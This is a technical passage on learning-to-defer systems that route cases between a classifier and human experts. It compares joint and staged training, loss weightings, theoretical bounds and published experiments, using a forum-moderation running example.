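During a head start, the classifier is trained to do well on every case, including those that the experts should handle. Keswani and colleagues warn that a long head start can therefore make the whole system worse. Their three-cluster experiment shows the reason most clearly, even though it has no head start.

The data are 1,000 artificial points with two features and a label of 0 or 1, split 80–20 into training and test sets. The points form three clusters of about equal size, spaced out along a diagonal:

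- The orange cluster has two well-separated halves, one with label 1 and the other with label 0. A straight line can separate them.
- The blue cluster lies further along the diagonal, and its labels are coin flips. Expert 1 is always right on blue points and guesses on all others.
- The green cluster lies furthest along, also with coin-flip labels. Expert 2 is always right on green points and guesses on all others.

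The classifier can only separate points with a straight line. Ideally, it labels the orange cluster and each expert labels one of the others. Keswani and colleagues trained the system for 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, with α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1. They compared it with two crowdsourcing methods that allocate tasks among workers and treat an already trained classifier as one more worker.

| System | Accuracy |
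|---|---|
| Classifier alone (a support vector machine) | about 0.67 |
| LL, which gives each worker a single reliability score | 0.67 |
| CrowdSelect, which models each worker's errors separately | about 0.83 |
| Joint training, one voter per case | 0.91 |
| Joint training, full weighted vote | 1.0 |

A classifier that is right on orange and guesses elsewhere scores 0.67, which matches the first row. The LL method does no better because a single score can't show that an expert is perfect on one cluster and useless on the rest. Joint training gave the largest voting weight to expert 1 on blue, to expert 2 on green and to the classifier on most of orange. Expert 1 also had a sizeable weight on some orange points, which did no harm in the full vote but lowered accuracy to 0.91 when the system drew a single voter for each case.

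A short calculation shows what would happen if the classifier trained first. Put every point at the centre of its group and fit a straight-line classifier to all of them with log-loss, the classifier loss in these experiments. The best fit gives label 1 a probability of 0.63 on the first half of orange and 0.56 on the second half. It therefore labels all of orange as 1 and gets half of it wrong, even though orange is the only cluster it could have learned. A steeper classifier could output 0.82 and 0.18 on the two halves, but the same slope would give label 1 a probability of about 0.01 on blue and even less on green. Half of those points do have label 1, so the log-loss would be enormous. (The support vector machine in the table did separate the two halves, but it is a different model with a different loss.)

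Setting α₁ to zero removes this problem. Once the experts have nearly all the voting weight on blue and green, the classifier gets almost no gradient there and can fit orange. This never happens with the head-start schedule, because α₁ stays at 1 until training ends. Lowering α₁ late in training would let the classifier fit orange, but Keswani and colleagues don't try it.

However, the experiment is unusually favourable to α₁ = 0. Both experts guess on orange, so deferring to them there has little advantage over using an untrained classifier. Forum reviewers are usually fairly good on the easy posts too, and a classifier without its own loss can get stuck in that situation.

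It is also unclear how much the classifier contributes to the perfect score. In the two-label version of the objective, the voting weights don't have to sum to one, and the system answers 0 whenever the score is below one half. The deferrer can therefore produce the label 0 on its own by giving every voter a weight near zero. Training pushes it in that direction on the second half of orange, where every point has label 0, because gradient descent lowers the weight of any voter that leans towards 1 and never raises any voter's weight. Keswani and colleagues plot the relative voting weights but don't report the classifier's own accuracy on orange, which would settle the question.

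### Training the deferrer only on errors

Keswani and colleagues propose the fourth setting as a remedy for the drawback of a head start. It keeps α₁ at 1 and sets α₂ for each example to 1 if the classifier's current label is wrong and to 0 if it is right, so the deferrer learns only from examples the classifier gets wrong. They report no experiment with this setting, and it has serious problems.

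The deferrer never trains on posts that the classifier labels correctly. If the classifier is right on 880 of 1,000 posts, the deferrer trains only on the 120 that the classifier got wrong. In the version of the objective with one score per label, each of these posts lowers the classifier's voting weight, and no post raises it. Only the deferrer's ability to tell from the text which posts resemble past errors keeps it from lowering the classifier's weight on other posts too.

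Suppose that on posts in some dialect the classifier is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 70%, with independent mistakes. The classifier should keep these posts. But the deferrer trains only on the 20% that the classifier gets wrong, and the reviewer is right on 70% of those. If the text doesn't show which posts the classifier will get wrong, the deferrer learns to send every post in the dialect to the reviewer, and accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

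The deferrer can also run out of training examples, because a large network may eventually label almost its whole training set correctly. At 99% training accuracy on 20,000 posts, only 200 posts still have a positive α₂, and many of them may be oddities or labelling mistakes. At 100%, the deferrer stops learning, although the classifier will still make errors on new posts. Using the classifier's errors on held-out posts would fix this, but the deferrer would still never train on posts the classifier labels correctly.

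It is also unclear whether this setting solves the problem it is meant for. The classifier loss still covers every case, so in the three-cluster task it would pull the classifier towards a compromise between orange and the coin-flip clusters. The convergence bound of Keswani and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it assumes constant loss weights, and here α₂ jumps whenever the classifier changes its label on a training example.

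A safer way to treat right and wrong examples differently is to keep a loss for both. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) do this in *I Know What I Don't Know* for cascades, in which a small model passes cases to a larger one when its confidence is low. They first train the small model in the usual way, then fine-tune it with two losses. They use cross-entropy on the examples the model currently gets right, and on the others a penalty that pulls its output towards equal probabilities for all labels. A weight between 0 and 1 multiplies the loss on correct examples, and one minus that weight multiplies the loss on wrong ones.

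Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tried five values of this weight on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. Their deferral score measures how well the small model's confidence ranks cases for deferral, with 1 for an ideal ranking and 0 for one no better than random.

| Weight on correct examples | CIFAR-10 system accuracy | CIFAR-10 deferral score | CIFAR-100 system accuracy | CIFAR-100 deferral score |
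|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.584 | 0.861 | 0.687 | 0.986 |
| 0.3 | 0.878 | 0.788 | 0.708 | 0.804 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.743 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| 0.7 | 0.910 | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 0.922 | 0.686 | 0.744 | 0.667 |

Moving weight towards the errors improved the ranking but lowered system accuracy on both datasets. At a weight of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the cascade did worse than the small model alone before fine-tuning (0.752). Coverage may explain part of this, because Mitra and colleagues kept the confidence threshold at 0.7 while the weight changed the confidences. Still, the results suggest that a better deferral signal doesn't guarantee a better system.

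### The missing sweep

Keswani and colleagues don't report how system accuracy and coverage change with the ratio of α₂ to α₁, which they could plot by training the same system at many ratios. In the 2021 paper they vary the number of experts from 10 to 35, the cost multiplier from 0.01 to 0.1, the dropout rate (how often training randomly ignores an expert's vote) from 0.1 to 0.9, and the committee size. The 2022 paper describes its single weight α as controlling the sequence of classifier and deferrer training, but doesn't vary it either.

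Later work doesn't seem to have filled the gap. Li and Passonneau come close, since their joint loss has separate weights on the classifier loss, the deferrer loss and a reward for good deferral decisions. They tuned all three on each of four datasets but published only the values they chose. The classifier and deferrer weights were equal on every dataset (0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 1), while the reward weight ranged from 1 to 15. This is weak evidence that equal weights are a decent default, because the search began from equal weights and the other ratios they tried are unknown.

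The only sweep they publish varies the reward for deferring a case that the classifier gets wrong. This reward is closer to a deferral threshold than to a training weight. With the rewards for bad decisions set to zero, as in the sweep, the reward term favours deferring whenever the classifier's chance of being right is below this value, so changing the value changes which decision is best.

Some joint losses fix the ratio between the classifier and deferral weights. In *DeferredSeg*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a system that passes individual pixels of medical images to experts. The terms that train the image model and the deferral decision always have equal weight. The objective also has adjustable weights on a term that keeps the deferred regions smooth and on another that spreads work among the experts, which the researchers set to 1 and 5 respectively.

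The nearest match comes from early classification, where a system reads a sequence item by item and decides when to stop and give a label. *Representation Learning of Tangled Key-Value Sequence Data for Early Classification* (2024) reports results for weights on the stopping policy from 0 to 10. Accuracy changed considerably, but the system stopped at about the same point in the sequence. A separate penalty on delay controlled the tradeoff between accuracy and stopping early. If deferral worked the same way, α₂ would affect the system's performance more than the number of posts that reach the reviewers. This is only a guess, because a stopping policy doesn't have to divide votes between the classifier and a group of experts.

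## When joint training beats training the classifier first

Staged training first fits the classifier to be as accurate as possible on all cases, then fits a deferrer for that fixed classifier. Charusaie and colleagues describe this as typical of existing deployments. It is simpler than joint training because each stage is a familiar training problem. But it has the same drawback as a long head start, because a classifier too simple to fit every case may fit cases better left to the human expert instead of those it should decide itself.

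### A classifier that can't fit everything

Suppose the forum's classifier can use only one kind of rule, which is to call a post offensive if it contains at least $k$ swear words. Training chooses $k$. The forum has 1,000 posts from two sections:

| Posts | Number | Swear words in each | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, polite | 200 | 1 | acceptable |
| General, abusive | 200 | 3 | offensive |
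| Gaming, veiled insults | 200 | 0 | offensive |
| Gaming, friendly banter | 400 | 5 | acceptable |

The reviewers are keen gamers who judge every gaming post correctly but only 70% of general posts. The deferrer sees only which section a post is in.

The most accurate rule for the whole forum has $k$ above 5. It labels every post acceptable and is right on 600 of the 1,000. Staged training therefore picks this rule, which is right on only half of the general posts. The deferrer then does best by sending both sections to the reviewers. System accuracy is 88%, and coverage is zero because the classifier decides no posts.

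Joint training would choose $k=2$. This rule is right on every general post and wrong on every gaming post, but the gaming posts go to the reviewers anyway. System accuracy is 100% and coverage is 40%, although the classifier's accuracy on all posts has fallen from 60% to 40%. No value of $k$ separates the gaming posts, and trying to fit them made the classifier less accurate on the general posts.

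*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves a general version of this for smooth losses. The gradient of the classifier loss averages to zero at the best classifier for all cases. That average is the sum of two parts, one from the cases the system keeps and one from the cases it defers. If the deferred part isn't zero, the kept part must be equal and opposite, so a small change to the classifier would improve it on the cases it answers. The staged classifier is therefore suboptimal unless the gradient on the deferred cases averages to zero.

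They illustrate this with 72 points, each with a single input between −3 and 3. The target follows a gentle S-curve on half of this range and a steep one on the other half, but the model is a single S-curve with adjustable steepness. Simulated experts make larger errors in some parts of the range than in others.

| Model trained on | Deferral policy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All points | None, the model answers everything | 0.0053 |
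| All points | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| The points it will keep | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| The points it will keep | Best for the model trained on all points | 0.0031 |

Training the model for the posts it will classify itself cuts the staged system's error by more than half. However, a classifier fitted to one deferral policy can do worse than the staged system under another, as the last row shows. If the gaming reviewers left the forum, the jointly trained rule would be useless on their posts. The staged rule would also do poorly on them, but it would at least classify the banter correctly. The forum would have to retrain both the classifier and the deferral policy.

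### How large the gap can be

Charusaie and colleagues bound how much worse staged training can do than joint training, using the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a family of two-label classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. The swear-word rules have a VC dimension of 1, because for any two posts, no $k$ makes the one with fewer swear words offensive and the one with more acceptable. Straight-line classifiers in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, and linear classifiers with $n$ features have a VC dimension of $n+1$.

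Let $d_H$ and $d_R$ be the VC dimensions of the classifier and deferrer families. Write $(\hat h,\hat r)$ for the staged solution and $(h^*,r^*)$ for the joint one, both found perfectly and with unlimited data. The theorem is

$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\;\leq\;\inf_{\mathcal H,\mathcal R}\;\sup_{\text{data, expert}}\big[L(\hat h,\hat r)-L(h^*,r^*)\big]\;\leq\;\frac{d_R}{d_H}.$$

The supremum is taken over data and experts, so it measures the worst case for staged training. The infimum is taken over pairs of families with the given dimensions, so it gives the mildest such worst case. The lower bound therefore means that, for every pair of families, staged training loses at least $1/(d_H+1)$ on some data and some expert. The upper bound means only that, for at least one pair, staged training never loses more than $d_R/d_H$.

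With $d_H=10$, the lower bound is 1/11, or about 9 percentage points of system accuracy. If $d_R=2$, the upper bound is 20 points. With $d_H=1{,}000$ and the same deferrer, the bounds fall to 0.1 and 0.2 points. When the deferrer family is at least as flexible as the classifier family, the upper bound is at least 100 points, so it is uninformative.

The proof of the lower bound works much like the gaming example. It uses $d_H+1$ posts, labeled so that the classifier can get any $d_H$ of them right but never all of them. The posts are almost equally common, with the first slightly more common than the rest and the last slightly less. The expert is right on every post except the last. Staged training produces a classifier that misclassifies only the last post, because it is the rarest, so the system is wrong there whoever answers. With joint training, the classifier gets only the first post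 wrong, and the system avoids any errors by sending that post to the expert.

This argument assumes that such a set of posts exists, which is true for linear classifiers but not for every family. For example, a family that can label ten particular posts freely and labels every other post acceptable has a VC dimension of 10. Staged training does as well as joint training for this family, because its label on one post never restricts its label on another. The 9-point figure therefore requires an extra condition on the family.

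The upper bound also depends on how flexible the classifier is on the posts that the forum actually gets, which the VC dimension doesn't measure. Charusaie and colleagues prove the bound with classifiers that can mark at most $d_H$ posts as offensive and deferrers that can send at most $d_R$ posts to the expert. The ratio arises because staged training wastes at most $d_R$ of those marks on posts that the expert answers. A different family of classifiers could label 100 gardening posts freely but have only the swear-word rule for everything else. Its VC dimension is 101, but the worst-case gap on the other posts is still 50 points.

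The general trend still makes sense. A rich enough classifier can fit both the general and gaming posts, so information about which kind the reviewers handle well doesn't help train it. Charusaie and colleagues stress that such a system may still need experts, even though training the classifier may not require information about them.

### The gap in experiments

Charusaie and colleagues tested the trend on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who is always right on five of the ten classes and guesses on the others. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, with 1 to 100 filters per convolutional layer, and kept the deferrer at the largest size. The advantage of joint training, averaged over ten runs, shrank as the classifier grew. They used simple networks because a modern one classifies nearly every CIFAR-10 image correctly, which leaves almost no gap to measure.

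*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader comparison, testing three joint losses and two staged methods. The joint losses are Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 loss, the single-expert form of the loss with separate yes-or-no outputs ("one-vs-all"), and a new loss with realizable consistency. Of the staged methods, "confidence only" defers the cases on which the classifier is least confident. "Confidence comparison" also trains a model of the expert's errors, and defers when the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the expert.

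| System accuracy | 2020 loss | One-vs-all | New loss | Confidence only | Confidence comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.795 | 0.747 | 0.621 |
| Hate speech | 0.913 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.966 | 0.968 |
| Very noisy photos | 0.707 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.743 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.899 | 0.905 |

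In the first row, which uses a small network and the same kind of half-perfect expert as before, all three joint losses beat the better staged method by 4 to 5 points. Confidence comparison does far worse, which is odd because it uses more information than the confidence-only method. Poor confidence estimates are a more likely cause than staging. Charusaie and colleagues used confidence comparison as their staged method, so poor confidence estimates may also explain part of the gap they measured.

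The advantage disappears with real human answers. Mozannar and colleagues report nine such tasks, including the four in the table. The best joint loss beat the best staged method on four of the nine, lost on four and tied on one, and the difference was never more than 0.8 points. Most of these systems started from large pre-trained networks. On hate speech, the "expert" was an annotator drawn at random for each post, whose mistakes may have had little pattern for a classifier to adapt to. The nine tasks don't show whether the strong networks or the unspecialised experts mattered more.

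### When expert labels are scarce

The theorem assumes unlimited data, but joint training needs examples with both the true label and the expert's own answer, which are expensive. A forum might have 100,000 old posts with settled labels, and another 2,000 that a current reviewer has also judged independently. Staged training can fit the classifier on the 100,000 posts and use the 2,000 for the deferrer. The joint method that Charusaie and colleagues analyse uses only the 2,000.

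They prove error bounds for both. The two bounds have similar terms for the deferrer, which learns from 2,000 posts either way, but they differ in the term for the classifier. A standard estimate of that term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d_H\log(e\,n/d_H)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of posts used to fit the classifier. With $d_H=10$, it is about 0.25 for 2,000 posts and 0.05 for 100,000. These are upper limits on the excess error, not predictions of it, and the number of expert-labelled posts needed for a given accuracy grows at the same rate under both methods.

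The result also assumes that the classifier family contains the best possible classifier, in which case joint training has no capacity advantage. Neither result covers a small classifier with few expert labels, where the two effects oppose each other.

Charusaie and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 images that had an expert label. Staged training did better than joint training when the share was small. They also tried fitting the classifier first on the images without expert labels, then training jointly on the rest. This improved on plain joint training but still did worse than staged training when expert labels were scarce.

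The weighted sum also allows an option they didn't test. The classifier loss needs no expert answers, so the forum could include all 102,000 posts in joint training and set α₂ to zero on the 100,000 that no reviewer has judged. The classifier would then learn from every post, but the large number of ordinary posts would also move it back towards the staged solution.

Another way to save expert labels is to choose which posts to ask about. Charusaie and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps every model of the expert's errors that fits the answers so far, and queries the expert only on posts where those models disagree. It then uses one of the remaining models to fill in the expert's errors on a large set of ordinary posts, and trains the classifier and deferrer jointly on that set. For a target error $\varepsilon$, the number of expert labels grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of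 $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is about 5 labels instead of 46,000.

The saving depends on strong assumptions, though. The families must contain a classifier and a deferrer that together make no errors, and the expert's mistakes must exactly follow a rule from a known family. Human reviewers are unlikely to satisfy the second assumption, since the same reviewer may judge two near-identical posts differently.

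### The difficulty of finding the best pair

Even with plenty of data, finding the best classifier and deferrer together can be computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues prove this for linear models with two labels. If some linear classifier and linear deferrer together make no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair with error below $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, unless NP = RP. (RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP.) Without deferral, linear programming finds an error-free linear classifier in polynomial time whenever one exists.

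The proof uses an expert who always answers 0. The system then answers 1 only if the classifier outputs 1 and the deferrer leaves the case to the classifier. Each condition holds on a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, so the system answers 1 on the overlap of two half-spaces. Learning such an overlap was already known to be hard, even when one fits the data perfectly.

This argument for staged training is weaker than it looks, because staged training doesn't find the best classifier and deferral policy either. It solves an easier problem, regardless of the system accuracy that results. The theorem also covers only the worst case, and the problem may be much easier on real data.

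Mozannar and colleagues solve small linear problems exactly, using a mixed-integer linear program with two yes-or-no variables per training example. On artificial data with 1,000 training examples, where the best possible test error was 7.5%, the exact method reached 11.2% and their new loss 17.8%. The best existing method, joint or staged, was the 2020 joint loss, at 21.4%. About 10 points of its error therefore came from the loss and its optimisation rather than from the limits of linear models.

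Up to a constant factor, their new loss is

$$-\log\big(p_y+\mathbb 1\{m=y\}\,p_\perp\big).$$

When the expert is right, training can lower the loss by raising either the output for the true label or the output for "defer", so the classifier doesn't have to fit the cases that the expert handles. The loss isn't jointly convex, which the hardness theorem explains, because a convex loss with the same guarantee would give a fast algorithm for a problem believed to have none. Gradient descent still reached zero training error on artificial data for which a linear classifier and a linear deferral policy can together make no errors.

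An earlier method, by Okati and colleagues, alternates between training the classifier and choosing which cases go to the expert. It starts with a classifier trained on all the training cases. It then ranks those cases by the classifier's loss minus the expert's, retrains the classifier on the cases where it does best relative to the expert, and repeats. Under mild conditions, each round lowers the system's loss. Ranking a case requires its true label and the expert's answer, which are missing for new cases, so the last step is to train a separate network to predict which cases go to the expert.

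Okati and colleagues tested their alternating method on 24,783 tweets and 10,000 galaxy images, and it had lower error than all four baselines, which included staged methods and the 2020 joint loss. In the later comparison by Mozannar and colleagues, it scored 0.906 on hate speech, below all five methods in the table above. Mozannar and colleagues note that they tested it outside its intended setting, because it requires the probability of each expert answer and they had only single answers.

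### Post-hoc deferral in 2026

Staged training has become more attractive as models have grown, because retraining a large pre-trained network to add a deferral option can take a prohibitive amount of compute. With a fixed classifier, a new team of reviewers requires only a new deferrer. Mao gives losses with consistency guarantees for this second stage, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* lists recent extensions to limited expert budgets, changing experts and adversarial inputs. These guarantees apply to the deferrer and don't recover accuracy that the classifier lost in the first stage by fitting the wrong cases.

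*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) presents a new way to train the deferrer. The method gives each training example two weights of the form $e^{-\ell/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a temperature and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss for one weight and the expert's loss for the other. Each set of weights produces a version of the data that emphasizes the examples on which that predictor does well. A small network learns to distinguish the two versions, and the system defers a case when the ratio of its density in the classifier's version to its density in the expert's version is below a threshold.

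For posts A and B from earlier, if an error counts as a loss of 1 and $\gamma=0.5$, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight 0.14. On post A, where the classifier is right 80% of the time and the reviewers 95%, the average weights are 0.83 and 0.96, a ratio of 0.86. On post B, they are 0.70 and 0.61, a ratio of 1.14. A threshold of 1 sends A to the reviewers and leaves B to the classifier, as the best rule does. If the reviewers are overloaded, the forum can lower the threshold without retraining.

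Soen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 and two sets of medical images, with 11 runs per setting. Both the classifier and the expert were neural networks, and the expert was usually larger. The researchers used clean data, training sets with random labels in some classes, and training sets with few examples of most classes. They also tested a specialist expert trained on only 20% of the examples outside its field.

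On clean data the methods performed similarly, and deferring based on the small network's confidence did well. In one CIFAR-100 setting, the small network alone classified about 65.2% of images correctly and the large one 69.4%. Sending the large network the half of the images on which the small network was least confident gave 70.2%, better than either network alone, while sending it a random half gave 67.3%.

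The differences appeared on the damaged data, where the new method was best or second best. Simple confidence and an earlier two-stage loss did extremely badly there with a specialist expert on skin images. A regression that predicts who will be right beat the new method in two settings but failed badly with a specialist on tissue images. The main benefit therefore seems to be robustness rather than higher accuracy in every setting.

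None of the baselines was jointly trained, so the experiments don't show how much fixing the classifier hurts performance. The deferrer also received only the classifier's output probabilities and features computed from them. These contain a lot of information about the image when there are 100 classes, but with the forum's two labels they amount to a single number, so a gaming post and a general post with the same probability would always get the same decision. A forum should probably give its deferrer the text as well.

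### Staged training as a setting of the loss weights

Joint training becomes staged training if the classifier gets a head start long enough to finish learning and is then frozen. With constant weights, joint training approaches the same solution as α₁/α₂ grows, because the classifier adapts less to the experts.

The swear-word example shows how low the ratio must be before joint training picks a different classifier. Use error rates in place of smooth losses, and let the deferrer always respond as well as it can:

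| Rule | Classifier error, all posts | System error | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything acceptable | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40α₁ + 0.12α₂ |
| Offensive from 2 swear words | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60α₁ |

The second rule has the lower sum only if α₂ is more than 1.67 times α₁. With equal weights, joint training would produce the staged classifier and lose 12 points of system accuracy. The head-start schedule of Keswani and colleagues wouldn't help, because its α₂ never exceeds α₁. Smooth losses would move the switching point, but the forum still can't assume that training both parts at once is enough to get the benefit of joint training.

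The ratio probably matters much less for a large pre-trained classifier, or for reviewers whose mistakes have little pattern, because the staged and joint solutions are then similar. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying confidence comparison first in any case, despite its poor result with the simulated expert. The choice between staged and joint training matters most when the classifier is small and the experts are much better on some kinds of case than on others, provided the forum has enough expert labels to learn which kinds.

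The forum can check this with little extra training by running one round of the alternating method. It trains a staged system, retrains a copy of the classifier on only the posts that the deferrer keeps, and compares the two classifiers on kept posts from a held-out set. If the copy is clearly more accurate, the original was less accurate on kept posts because it was also trained to fit posts that the reviewers answer.

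## Weighting examples by who gets them right

The loss weights α₁ and α₂ normally treat all training examples alike, but an objective can give each example its own weight, depending on whether the expert or the classifier gets it right. Mozannar and Sontag do this with an *expert-correct weight* ρ (α in their notation), which multiplies the classification term on examples that the expert gets right. With ρ below 1, a classifier too simple to fit every example can concentrate on cases where the expert is often wrong. But ρ also changes which cases the system defers, and can make it defer cases that the classifier would have handled better.

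### Adding ρ to the shared softmax

In Mozannar and Sontag's loss, "defer" is one extra label that shares a softmax with the real ones. They derive the loss from cost-sensitive classification, where each possible choice has its own cost on each example. The logarithm of each output gets a weight equal to what that choice saves compared with the most expensive one. If the expert is right, the true label and "defer" each save one error, so both get a weight of 1. If the expert is wrong, only the true label saves anything. (Deferral costs and extra experts fit into the same construction.)

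The version with ρ is

$$-\big(\rho\,\mathbb 1\{m=y\}+\mathbb 1\{m\neq y\}\big)\log p_y\;-\;\mathbb 1\{m=y\}\log p_\perp ,$$

which is the original loss when ρ = 1.

If a network is flexible enough to memorise its training set, its best output for the true label is 1 at any ρ on examples the expert gets wrong. On examples the expert gets right, its best outputs are $\rho/(1+\rho)$ for the true label and $1/(1+\rho)$ for "defer". These are equal at ρ = 1, but at ρ = 0.5 they are ⅓ and ⅔, so the network defers.

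At ρ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on relabelled data. Examples the expert gets right are labelled "defer", and the rest keep their original labels, so the classifier learns to predict those labels only from examples the expert gets wrong.

### How ρ changes the decision rule

On new cases the network can't know whether the expert will be right, so what matters is the average over cases that look alike. Suppose that the top label for such cases has probability $p$, and that the expert is right with probability $a$ whatever the true label is. The classification term has weight 1 when the expert is wrong and ρ when the expert is right. On average, then, the top label's logarithm has weight $p(1-a+\rho a)$, while the logarithm of the "defer" output has weight $a$. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these weights, so the system defers when

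$$a\;\geq\;p\,(1-a+\rho a).$$

At ρ = 1 the rule reduces to $a\geq p$, which is the best rule. If $p=0.9$ and $a=0.8$, the classifier should keep the case, and at ρ = 1 it does, because the right-hand side is 0.9. The right-hand side drops to 0.54 at ρ = 0.5 and to 0.18 at ρ = 0. In both settings the case goes to the expert, and accuracy on such cases falls from 90% to 80%.

Solving for $a$ gives the lowest expert accuracy at which the system defers, $p/(1+(1-\rho)p)$:

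| ρ | Top label at 0.6 | Top label at 0.9 | Top label certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | never defers | never defers |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

At ρ = 0, an expert who is right 48% of the time would get a case that the classifier labels correctly 90% of the time. The last column is even more worrying for a forum, because with ρ = 0.5 and ideal training, reviewers who are right on more than two thirds of every kind of post would get every post, including those on which the classifier is certain.

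Moving terms around shows what kind of number ρ is. The rule is the same as

$$a+(1-\rho)\,p\,a\;\geq\;p .$$

A deferral cost $c$ gives the rule $a-c\geq p$, so a ρ below 1 acts as a negative cost, which favors the expert. The size of this negative cost is $1-\rho$ times the probability that the classifier and the expert are both right. In the worked case it is 0.36 at ρ = 0.5, which outweighs the expert's disadvantage of 0.1.

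Mozannar and Sontag note that the loss is no longer consistent for the original goal when ρ isn't 1. It is instead consistent for a goal in which a correct label from the classifier counts for only ρ if the expert would have been right too. More data or a bigger network won't remove this effect. Although developers use ρ to steer training, it is one of the settings that define the goal.

A ρ above 1 discourages deferral. Even a perfect expert then gets a case only if the top label's probability is at most $1/\rho$. With two labels that probability is never below ½, so any ρ above 2 prevents deferral. Mozannar and Sontag suggest trying evenly spaced values of ρ from 0 to 10 and adjusting the deferral threshold after training. For a forum with two labels, most of that range is usable only because the threshold can be adjusted.

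If the expert's accuracy depends on the true label, ρ can also change which label the classifier picks. Suppose 60% of posts of some kind are acceptable, and reviewers recognise 90% of the acceptable ones but only half of the offensive ones. At ρ = 0 the ideal outputs are 0.06 for "acceptable", 0.20 for "offensive" and 0.74 for "defer". Deferring is the right decision, since the reviewers are right 74% of the time. But if no reviewer is on duty and the forum uses the larger of the two label outputs, it will take down posts that are probably acceptable, because the classifier has learned which label is likely when the reviewers are wrong.

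Posts A and B from the moderation queue are much less extreme. Post A goes to the reviewers at any ρ up to 1, as it should. Post B, where the classifier is right 65% of the time and the reviewers 55%, stays with the classifier only if ρ is above 0.72. Below that, it also goes to the reviewers, which raises the average error on the two posts from 0.20 to 0.25.

### Specialising the classifier without deferring too much

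In return, the developer gets a specialised classifier. For example, the forum's classifier can only count swear words. The forum has 400 general posts, which the reviewers judge correctly 70% of the time, and 600 gaming posts, which they always judge correctly. If we replace the smooth loss with weighted errors, each gaming post has weight ρ and each general post has an average weight of $0.3+0.7\rho$.

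| Rule | Errors on general posts | Errors on gaming posts | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything acceptable | 200 | 200 | 60 + 340ρ |
| Offensive from 2 swear words | 0 | 600 | 600ρ |

Training produces the specialised rule, which is right on every general post, if ρ is below 0.23. But with $p=1$ and $a=0.7$, the system keeps the general posts for the classifier only if ρ is above 0.57, so no value of ρ satisfies both conditions. At ρ = 0.2, training would produce the classifier the forum needs, but the system would send all 1,000 posts to the reviewers. System accuracy would be 88%, the same as with staged training.

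The forum can fix this by requiring a bigger margin before the system defers. At ρ = 0.2, the "defer" output on general posts is about 1.6 times the top label's. On gaming posts the ratio is much larger, because the specialised rule is wrong on all of them. If the system defers only when the ratio is above 2, the classifier keeps the general posts, the reviewers get the gaming posts, and accuracy is 100% at 40% coverage. Mozannar and Sontag include such a threshold in their practical guide and tune it on validation data.

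A threshold can't always correct this, though. At ρ = 0 the ratio is $a/(p(1-a))$. A post with $p=0.99$ and $a=0.95$, which the classifier should keep, has a ratio of 19. A post with $p=0.6$ and $a=0.7$, which should go to the reviewers, has a ratio of only 3.9, so any threshold that defers it also defers the first post.

Lowering ρ also means that the classifier learns from fewer examples, and that a larger share of them are mislabelled. Suppose reviewers are right on 95% of posts, the forum's records have the wrong label on 2% of posts, and these mistakes are independent. The reviewers then disagree with the recorded label on about 68 posts in every 1,000, and on 19 of those the record is wrong. At ρ = 1, mislabelled posts have 2% of the weight in the classification term. Their share is 3.7% at ρ = 0.5 and 28% at ρ = 0, where the classifier learns labels only from those 68 posts. The problem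 gets worse as experts become more accurate, so a very low ρ makes sense only for experts who are often wrong.

### Experiments with linear models

Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 trials on artificial data to test whether ρ helps a restricted classifier. Each trial used 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points, each with ten features. The points belonged to two groups, with random proportions and cluster positions. The simulated expert followed the best linear boundary for one of the groups. The classifier and deferrer were also linear, so their best strategy was to leave that group to the expert and fit the other.

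Of the three values of ρ tested (0, 0.5 and 1), 0 performed best. The confidence baseline was the staged confidence-comparison method described earlier, with linear models.

| Comparison with ρ = 0 | Average advantage of ρ = 0, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 6.39 | 3.71 to 9.06 |
| Older inconsistent joint loss | 2.01 | 0.14 to 4.06 |
| Oracle that knows the groups | 0.22 | −1.71 to 2.15 |

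The oracle's classifier was trained only on the group that the expert handled badly, so matching it is a strong result. With a positive ρ, the joint loss only matched the confidence baseline. Mozannar and Sontag argue that any positive weight still trains the model to fit labels in the group it should leave to the expert, and a linear model can't do that and also adapt to the expert.

They report no coverage for these trials, however, and some of the gain may come from extra deferral. The expert's boundary could easily leave most of the other group on one side, in which case the expert would be right on one label in that group and wrong on the other. If the two labels are easy to tell apart, a network trained at ρ = 0 defers the points the expert gets right and labels the rest itself. This is accurate, but it defers more cases than the oracle would.

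### Experiments on images

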